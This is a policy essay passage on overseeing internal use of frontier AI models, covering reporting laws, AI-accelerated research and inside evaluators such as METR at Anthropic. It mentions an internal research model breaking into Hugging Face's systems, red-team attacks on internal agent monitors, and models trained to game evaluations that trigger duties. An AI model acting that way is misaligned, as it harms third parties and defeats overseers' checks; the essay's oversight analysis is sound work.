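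In-house versions can also be riskier than the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company may let such a model change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Users, independent researchers and journalists notice problems after a release, but they can't observe a model that is only used internally.

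### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has the clearest duties now in force. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large frontier developer's published framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing.

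That wording gives a company some discretion. The state doesn't have to approve the alternative schedule, and because the duty is to summarise "any assessment", a company might not have to report anything for a quarter in which it made none. But the company must follow its own published framework, so it can't skip assessments it committed to there. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

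New York's RAISE Act will add nearly the same duties in January 2027. The bill text from the New York State Senate is slightly stricter about the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

In the EU, companies can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show they comply with the AI Act. As Kwon and Casper explain, signatories agree to assess systemic risk over a model's whole lifecycle, including before release. More training compute, more inference compute or access to new tools can each require a new evaluation.

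| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| How often | Every three months, or on another schedule the company sets | Every three months | When the company judges that a change is material |
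| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on the harm |
| What the public sees | The framework, and reports on released models | The framework, and reports on released models | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |

The quarterly summaries are confidential in both states. The example lab would normally send California two of them, each covering 13 rounds of retraining, during its half-year without buying chips. These summaries are the main way a regulator would learn about the upgrades.

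However, the summaries concern catastrophic risk, and none of these laws requires a lab to report how fast it is progressing. A lab could double its pace and truthfully report that the risk was still low. The incident rules don't require it to report the speedup either, since rapid improvement is not in itself an incident.

### Models that a company never sells

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Prompted by the incident, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may cover models like this one.

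Kwon and Casper set out the legal argument, which takes four steps:

1. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, and its definition of this includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. The duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market, which at first seems to leave in-house models out.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
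4. A research agent is such a system, because the company has to connect the model to tools, code and computers before it can do research.

The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think AI used to speed up the development of commercial models would not qualify. The exemption suits a model that researchers build to study, such as one with a deliberately planted flaw.

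The third step is the weakest, because Recital 97 also contains an exception to the duties for models that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that research is an internal process. The Commission could reply that an AI company can't provide its next product without research, which seems the better argument if agents do most of the work on that product. But recitals only help to interpret the Act, and the point doesn't appear to have reached a court.

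Geography is another difficulty. Kwon and Casper's reading applies to systems that a company puts into service in the EU. A lab whose agents run in Texas for staff in California could argue that it has put nothing into service there.

The Act covers the example lab's weekly upgrades in any case, because they belong to a model that the lab already sells in the EU, and the Commission counts later development as part of the same model. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a successor that the lab trains from scratch and keeps for its own research. Even if it does, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework, because the Code requires detailed Model Reports when a company places a model on the market. A regulator that accepted the argument from Recital 97 could reasonably ask for the Model Report too.

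### The FRONTIER Act

The House's FRONTIER Act would create federal duties on internal use, but it was still a bill in December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session on it in September, with new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. There is no sign that the bill has reached the House floor. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

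The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers by size over the previous three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Every three months, large developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. An official would have to agree to any other schedule, a requirement California does not have. Developers would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow their own frameworks.

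Very large developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, for internal use as well as for released models. It would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It would report every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it.

The example lab would probably not need a verifier. It spends about $1.05 billion a year on research compute, or $3.2 billion over three years. To reach the top tier, it would also have to spend more than twice that three-year total on salaries and other development costs. Anthropic's recent spending would put it well above the top tier's threshold. The three-year window also helps with labs that own their chips, since a large purchase would keep counting for three years.

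Other parts of the bill are less well suited to AI progress on fixed hardware. Officials reviewing the thresholds would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but they could only raise the thresholds, not lower them as algorithms improve. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, so retraining a model in-house would probably not count.

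According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, a provision aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The federal duties might then be the only ones in the United States that apply to internal use.

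### Three gaps, and which have narrowed

Kwon and Casper examined the main EU and American rules, including one federal proposal, as they stood in January 2026. They found that the rules' scope is unclear, that assessments are tied to single points in time, and that regulators lack the information to know what is happening.

The scope of the California and New York rules is unclear largely because neither state defines "extensively". A company can't tell whether the word refers to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. The federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban the deployment of models that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't stop a lab from using a model in-house.

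This gap has narrowed slightly. The European Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026, so a lab that wrongly assumes its internal models are exempt now risks a fine. The FRONTIER Act would drop the word "extensively" and have frameworks cover any decision to use a frontier model internally. The two state laws still don't define "extensively".

The timing of assessments has improved least. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, although the company considered each change too small to disclose. The EU Code has the same weakness, because its duty to reassess depends on whether the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety argument no longer holds. The FRONTIER Act would have officials write the criteria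 for substantial changes, but those criteria would help here only if they went beyond the bill's emphasis on deployment.

Regulators lack information partly because they can't demand it until they know that a law applies. But to show that it applies, they may need to know how much compute a lab used and what it does with the model. New York's register of large developers will help from 2027, although it will list companies and not their internal models. The quarterly summaries give a company's conclusions without the test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them.

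Voluntary disclosure has narrowed this gap more than any law has. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026 and showed METR evidence that the public didn't see. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was at first sceptical of the reports but now thinks they reveal a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. However, Anthropic could stop disclosing at any time, and regulators learn nothing about other labs from its reports.

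### What a useful report contains

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* so that a single report could meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU Code. The guide recommends a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. The company should argue in the report why the model is safe to use, not merely list the tests it ran. To keep the work manageable, the company can usually focus the report on its most capable or riskiest internal model.

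The guide pairs each kind of threat, such as an insider, with the factors that would let it cause harm, and lists indicators to report for each pair. Companies would report the insider indicators mainly to regulators in confidence, presumably because publishing weak points would help insiders exploit them.

For the fixed-hardware case, a regulator would want some facts about speed as well as risk. Combining the guide with Kwon and Casper's account of internal use and the measurements discussed earlier, a report on the example lab's research agents might include:

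- which model the agents run on, and how its scores have changed since the last report
- which safeguards the company has removed for internal users
- what the agents can do without approval, such as starting training runs or changing code
- how many GPU-hours they used, and for what kinds of research
- results from the latest training run of a fixed size
- the company's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research, with the data behind it

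METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why the underlying data matter. The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its original review, METR agreed, but it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

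The faults in the staff survey, described earlier, were part of the problem. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Its most important criticism for this case was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate progress before research was fully automated. A lab whose researchers still make the main decisions could progress several times as fast as before, and an assessment of only whether AI could replace those researchers would miss this. METR advised Anthropic to report other evidence too, especially leading indicators of AI progress.

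The August report did consider acceleration, and estimated it at less than a doubling. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident than before in rating the risk from automated research as low, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models already scored so well on these tests that they couldn't measure further gains. In its November review, described earlier, METR again accepted that the risk was low.

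METR accepted the February report's conclusion, but for different reasons from the company's. An official who had only a short summary, which is what SB 53 requires, would have seen the conclusion but had little chance of noticing that the company's argument for it was weak.

### How far a lab gets between reports

A reporting interval that suits one pace of progress can be far too long for a faster one. If a lab reports every three months, the progress it makes between reports would have taken six months at its old pace if it now moves twice as fast, and thirty months if it moves ten times as fast.

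The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year. The last column gives the reporting interval that would limit the change between reports to three months of progress at that old pace.

| Pace compared with before | Former progress between quarterly reports | Efficiency gain between reports | Interval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 3 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 1.7-fold | 6.5 weeks |
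| 5 times | 15 months | 3.9-fold | 18 days |
| 10 times | 30 months | 15.6-fold | 9 days |

In the last row, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the time of one report would take 6.4 × 10^24 by the next, which is below the EU's threshold. The gain would be about 18 points on Epoch AI's capability index, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made that improvement with the help of a growing supply of chips.

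METR's central estimate in October was that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, so the second row may already describe one company. Anthropic publishes risk reports about every six months. At double the pace, it would make as much progress between reports as it used to make in a year. Outside review adds further delay. METR reviewed the February report in May and the August report in November, by which time the models in the August report were four months old.

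A whole period of internal use can also fall between two reports. If a lab reports every 13 weeks and uses a model in-house for six weeks before release, there is a 54 percent chance that no report is due during those six weeks, assuming random timing. The regulator would then first read about the internal use after the model's release.

### Dates or triggers

Fixed dates let a regulator know when to expect a report and notice when one is missing. They also don't depend on the company deciding that something important has happened. Reporting every nine days would give the most frequent updates, but nobody could write or read a full risk assessment that often, given that Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages.

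The alternative is a trigger based on capability. In the simplest version, which the guide uses, a new report is due when a substantially more capable model enters internal use. But a lab that retrains weekly may never have an obvious new model. At the old pace, each weekly round would improve efficiency by about 2 percent, or 0.14 points on Epoch AI's index, which is too small to measure. Over half a year, they would add up to about 3.6 points.

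A rule can avoid this by comparing the current model with the one in the last report rather than with last week's version. Suppose a new report is due when the lab's best internal model gains 4.5 points, equivalent to doubling the efficiency of its algorithms. At the old pace, better algorithms alone would take about 7.6 months to trigger a report. At twice that pace they would take 3.8 months, and at ten times that pace about 23 days.

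Quarterly reports would therefore come due before the capability trigger was reached, unless progress exceeded about 2.5 times the old pace. It makes sense to require a report at whichever comes first. For gains between the regular reports, a short notice with the new scores and the agents' permissions would be enough, and the regulator could ask for more.

Capability scores are noisy, however, and a company that controls the tests might choose ones on which its models already score near the maximum. Kwon and Casper also warn that companies could train models to do well or badly on any evaluation that triggers a duty. A regulator could reduce the last two problems by choosing the tests itself and replacing them regularly.

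The speed of AI progress works better as a figure included in every report than as the only trigger for one. Speed is the actual concern, and Anthropic's own threshold, a doubling of the earlier pace, is based on it. But a trend takes several models to establish, and even METR's 11 weeks of work on Anthropic's data left a wide range of estimates. By the time a regulator could prove that a lab had crossed the threshold, the lab might be well past it.

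Kwon and Casper also suggest that duties could begin once a company's total inference compute passes a limit. This would be harder to game, although it might not track risk closely. If the example lab gave 20,000 chips to research agents, they would use 10 million GPU-hours in about three weeks, or in one week with 60,000 chips. Reports would arrive more often as the lab automated more of its work, and an auditor could check the GPU-hour count against the job log. But the count would not change if the same chips ran a much better model, so this trigger would need to be combined with one based on capability.

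### Objections from companies

The most serious objection concerns trade secrets. A detailed report on internal models might reveal how a lab trains and tests them, and competitors could obtain it through a leak, a security breach or a public records request. Kwon and Casper accept that this concern is legitimate, but reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle secrets of similar value.

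The laws also offer some protection for sensitive information. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents, as long as they keep the full version for five years. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could require its compliance auditor to read sensitive material on the company's premises and take no copies. That is safer than sending model weights or training code to a government office, which would become another target for spies. The most capable internal models are already attractive targets, and Kwon and Casper argue that competition pushes companies to put speed ahead of protecting them.

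Companies can also object that research is not deployment. Scientists try out many half-finished models, and a duty to assess each one would slow harmless experiments, including safety research. This is a good argument against covering every model on a lab's servers, but a weaker one against covering only the models the company relies on. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, not on whether the company calls it research. They would consider, for example, whether it does important work, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. A model that an employee tests for an afternoon would be exempt, but one that starts training runs every night would be covered. The drawback is that regulators would depend on the company to describe honestly what each system does.

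The burden of reporting is a weaker objection for the largest labs, because they already assess models before release and an internal-use rule would mostly require them to do some of that work sooner. Several laws requiring slightly different reports would waste effort, but a common format like the guide's would remove much of the duplication. Labs can also keep using a model while officials read the report, so reporting should slow them only slightly. Emergency orders, however, could halt research that turns out to be safe, which is a reason for the time limits and court review in the FRONTIER Act.

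The penalties may be too small to change a determined company's behaviour. The bill's ordinary fine is up to $1 million per violation per day. At $2 per GPU-hour, the example cluster costs $4.8 million a day to rent, so a lab might choose to pay the fine for a single violation rather than comply. The fine for breaking an emergency order would be up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

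A fine also requires someone to discover the violation, and when a model never leaves the company, that person will often be an employee. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for staff concerns, and it protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who works only on capabilities may not qualify for this protection, but could be the first to notice that the agents had started doing most of the research. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

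## Checking a handful of sites from outside

Companies write their own compute reports and risk reports. An outsider who can read the underlying records and question the researchers could check those reports, and might notice rapid progress before the next one is due. But few people can do this work, so outside checks are practical only if rapid software-driven progress would happen at a small number of companies.

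### Why a fast rise could start in few places

Few companies can get far with the software loop, because it takes both a model good enough to do much of the research and enough chips to run many copies of that model alongside their experiments.

A fast rise would also leave rivals little time to catch up. Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead when its pace of progress rises tenfold, while its nearest rival continues as before. Three months later, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace and the rival has made three, so the gap has grown from six months to 33. If the leader had only doubled its pace, the gap would be nine months. With a slower rise, more companies would have time to follow, but overseers would also have more time to reach them.

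The evidence so far is consistent with progress speeding up at some labs before others. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Google DeepMind has one of the largest supplies of compute, so a list of big clusters shows where a speed-up could happen but not where it will happen first.

### Few companies but many buildings

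According to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, 86 data centres hold about 44 percent of global AI compute, an average of about half a percent each. The five developers with the most compute probably have less than half of the global total together. If their share is 45 percent, it would fill about 88 average-sized sites, or nearly 18 per developer. The true number may be lower, because labs also use some much larger sites, such as the one Anthropic rents from SpaceX's AI business.

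Barnett also says most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The United States has about nine times as much as China. Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

Inspectors would therefore have to deal with about a handful of companies, but somewhat more sites. An inspector can learn most about software progress at a company's offices, where the researchers work and staff can open the job logs and test scores. Visits to data centres are mainly useful for checking that the logs include all the chips.

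### How the number could grow

The leading labs may be very close in capability. If the second lab is two months behind at the old pace, it will reach the point where the leader's progress began to accelerate two months after the leader did. Inspectors who had put all their staff into the leading lab would then have about eight weeks to get started at the second, less time than METR needed for its one study of Anthropic. Labs also learn from each other, so inspectors at each company would need to pool their figures.

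When a company rents computing capacity, it is harder to see everything it is doing. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one cloud provider can split its work among several, and that software for recognising training runs becomes less accurate when a run is spread across providers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that a developer can also rent chips in another country to avoid checks that depend on where the hardware is. The compute reports discussed earlier would help because they would count chips by user.

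A thief could also copy a model's weights and use them elsewhere. According to Barnett, the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. If a rival with a large cluster stole the leader's best research model, it could start its own software loop from nearly the same level.

A thief with only a few chips could run the model and might do serious harm with its existing abilities. Improving it quickly would be much harder. If AI did nearly all the research, a group with 1,000 chips could run about a hundredth as many AI researchers and experiments as a lab with 100,000.

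That protection weakens as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 after one year. After the 60-fold gain estimated for catching up, it would take about 1,700. Watching a few companies could gain time at the start of a rapid rise but would not contain the results for long.

### Four kinds of access

Outsiders could get documents on request, work inside the company as independent evaluators, be stationed there permanently as government inspectors, or use technical tools to check what the chips are doing. The timings in the table are rough judgements.

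| Access | What it could show on a fixed cluster | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | The company's own estimate of its progress, and whether the argument holds up | One to three months | Covers only what the company measured and wrote down |
| Evaluators inside the company | Scores of unreleased models, use of AI agents, researchers' explanations | Weeks for a new team, days for an established one | The company can refuse requests or end the arrangement |
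| Resident government inspectors | The same, with comparisons between companies | Days | Needs a law, scarce experts and limits on officials |
| Technical checks on workloads | Chips moving between training, customers and other uses | Hours to days | Can't see that the same chips are producing better AI |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an example of document access. The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. The review came out on 20 October, about two months after the report. In that time, a lab moving at ten times its old pace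 would have made as much progress as it used to make in about 20 months.

Evaluators inside a company can ask for the data behind a claim and test whether the company would notice a problem by itself. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and another worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to do the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These tests matter for measuring progress as well as for safety, because a lab with unreliable records of what its agents do can't accurately report how much of its research the agents perform.

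Resident government inspectors are still only a proposal for AI. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI, to place staff inside the leading companies to follow major research projects, internal AI use and risk management. The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI at least 184 staff and at least $84 million a year for all its work.

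Technical checks are fast but detect less. In Ansari's survey of monitoring methods, software using signs such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, though only where the operator was cooperating. Such a tool might reveal within a day that a lab had moved 30,000 chips from serving customers to training, but it would not reveal that the lab had found a better algorithm without reassigning any chips. AI research agents would also be hard to spot, because their power use may be much like that of a model answering customers.

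### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the best available test of what evaluators can learn from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny, it ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR in. They add that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it model access and free compute for tests.

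The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on initial training and reinforcement learning, the compute that went into each, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica also lists staffing data and employee surveys. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented.

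One of the most valuable records was the date when most employees could start using each model. An outsider who relies on release dates learns of a model only when customers get it, and may never learn of models that are only used internally.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic could still turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test for itself. METR therefore relied on the company's own scores. It could question the staff who produced them but could not repeat the tests.

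The limits on publication were tighter. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to move faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who wants slower AI progress, but it only justifies keeping the evidence from the public. A government official bound to secrecy could see the evidence without helping a competitor. METR says that readers currently have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

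METR said much of the hidden evidence was also open to several interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would let more experts try, but might not produce a clear answer.

The study took 11 weeks, which is quick for its depth but slow compared with how fast AI could be advancing. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken about five months. At ten times the old pace, it would have made more than two years' worth. An evaluator who begins only after suspecting a rapid rise could easily finish after the most important part of it.

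Anthropic has since moved towards a more permanent arrangement. In October, it announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, desks and access to internal tools, but Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

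Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this access in September and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison and argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside.

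METR's public criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, described earlier, suggests that METR isn't captive to Anthropic. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there, whereas a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave after an unwelcome report.

### A permanent version at five companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already proposed a broader scheme, with regular assessments of each company as a whole that METR would combine into public assessments of the industry. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. SpaceX, which runs the largest data centre, is not among them, so a voluntary scheme might miss an important site.

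These figures are illustrative. METR's study took 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take 550 person-weeks a year, or about 12 full-time people. Permanent monitoring would need more people, because METR tested no unreleased models and did not audit every use of the company's chips. A fuller scheme could start with six evaluators at each company, the number METR now has at Anthropic.

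| Staff | At each company | Total for five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Resident evaluators | 6 | 30 |
| Compute auditors, who check the job logs | 1 | 5 |
| Central team, which runs common tests and compares companies | None | 10 |
| Security and legal staff | None | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 50 |

The budget proposed for CAISI comes to about $457,000 per employee, so 50 people would cost around $23 million a year. That is about five days' rent for the example cluster of 100,000 H100s. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, which would cover the staff for three years. Finding 50 people with the right skills would probably be harder than paying them, because the labs want to hire the same people.

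Running the tests would cost more than paying the staff. The fixed-size training run described earlier costs about $1.4 million. Running it every month at five companies would cost $83 million a year, although each run would use only 1 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster's monthly capacity.

Monthly tests would detect a very fast rise sooner than the current system would. At the old pace of threefold a year, better algorithms add about 0.6 points a month on Epoch AI's capability index. Twice that pace would add 1.2 points, which might be hard to distinguish from noise for several months. Ten times the pace would add nearly 6 points, which evaluators should notice after one test. The tests would miss some improvements, including methods that work only in larger runs.

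To interpret these results, the evaluators would need regular access to:

- the scores of every model in internal use, and the date staff began using each one
- the job logs and the division of compute between experiments, training and AI agents
- the unreleased models, so that they can run their own tests
- researchers of their choice, in private

Voluntary agreements could provide all of this, as Anthropic has partly shown. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But a scheme that must work during a dispute would need a law. The law would have to give evaluators the right to enter and stay without an invitation, to get records within a few days, and to pass unredacted evidence to a named official. It would also have to penalize companies for false records or for punishing staff who talk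 to evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have some of these powers, but they would normally report only every six months. In that time, a lab working at ten times its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in five years, so the verifiers would need a faster way to report urgent findings.

Rules for the evaluators should bar them from holding shares in the companies and require them to keep secrets and protect what they learn. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole an access key for public models from METR and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A body that held the secrets of five leading labs would attract much more capable attackers, so evaluators should probably leave the most sensitive data on each lab's own machines.

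Evaluators also shouldn't be asked for more certainty than they can provide. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science supports it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. The pace of progress is easier to measure, though still not easy, as METR's wide range shows. An evaluator might find that a lab's progress had sped up fivefold and still be unable to tell whether its newest model was safe.

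### The state of verification technology

Inspectors at an American lab can learn much of what they need from ordinary records, because the company can face penalties for lying. Rival governments may not trust each other's records or inspectors, so they would want machines that can confirm what chips are doing without revealing secrets, and much of that technology does not exist yet.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods on a four-step scale from ready to speculative. Cloud billing records, rough estimates from power use, and workload recognition at cooperative sites are ready now. The methods most important for treaties are the least mature. Counters built into tamper-resistant chips, for example, still need research, and at the development times given earlier they would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread.

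Ansari argues for equipment that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than equipment that nobody could defeat. This standard is more realistic and would still give a company or government good reason not to cheat.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes several options that fall between relying on today's records and building new chips. Some recent chips can run an agreed test while hiding the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the company, although this protection may not withstand attacks by a state. Operators could add tamper-detecting meters for power and network traffic to existing machines, but the meters can't reveal what a computation is for. Governments could also build and guard a neutral data centre together. For checks built into hardware that would work between states, the most optimistic expert estimate is tens of millions of dollars and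 two years to reach large-scale production. The most pessimistic is that it can't be done.

Fist and colleagues propose a programme to find out. CAISI and industry would jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would set up test sites with AI hardware for government, companies and nonprofits, run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation would fund longer-term research.

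Workload recognition does well when operators cooperate, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. At the test sites, one team could try to fool a monitor while another improved it, without risking a real lab's secrets. Researchers could then use the data centre to test whether the separate tools work together at scale and how much they slow the chips down. The test sites and the data centre both seem worth building even if governments never agree to pace AI, since the same tools could help protect model weights from theft.

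Even with a fully verifiable data centre, a lab could prove only how it had used its chips, so someone would still have to test the models.

### Who may act on a finding

Detecting a rapid rise achieves little if nobody can respond to it. METR can publish its conclusions, within the limits Anthropic sets, but it can't order the company to slow down or add safeguards. Inspectors should not have that power, because someone who both judges the evidence and gives the orders is hard to hold accountable.

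Fist and colleagues argue that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a shift of resources away from dangerous research. They want CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House official or cabinet member. CAISI could then warn the right person, but that person would also need legal authority to act.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would provide some of that authority, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. An inspector might have excellent evidence that a lab was progressing ten times as fast as before, but no proof that any particular catastrophe was near. Lawmakers who want officials to respond to speed alone would have to make it a ground for action in the law.

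They should also agree on the threshold in advance. Anthropic and Cotra have already disagreed about whether the company has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an emergency, a disagreement like that could take weeks to settle, and if progress were ten times faster, each of those weeks would bring as much progress as ten weeks did before. To be usable, the threshold needs a specified test, a comparison period and a named person who decides whether a lab has crossed it.

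For example, if a lab gained more than 2 points in each of two monthly fixed-size tests, or over three times the old pace, evaluators might have to alert the official within two days and test the lab weekly. If it gained 6 points in one month, it might have to move some of its research chips to serving customers while officials investigated. These numbers are only illustrative. Setting a real threshold would require trial runs to find out how often noise would cause a false alarm, since a needless halt at one company could let a less careful one take the lead.

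Officials could also misuse the power by halting one company to help another, punishing a firm for its politics, or using what inspectors learn to get secret access to a company's best models. Fist and colleagues require that any policy not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Leaving the decision to the leading lab could concentrate power too, so it is not a safe alternative.

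Several ordinary protections would help. The same thresholds should apply to every company above a certain size. Orders should expire unless the official renews them with reasons, and a court should be able to overturn them quickly. Inspectors should work for a different body from the official who gives the orders, and should keep a record of every warning. If the official ignores a warning, the inspectors should be able to take it to Congress in confidence. Congress can also demand evidence, and Mowshowitz has already urged it to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report.
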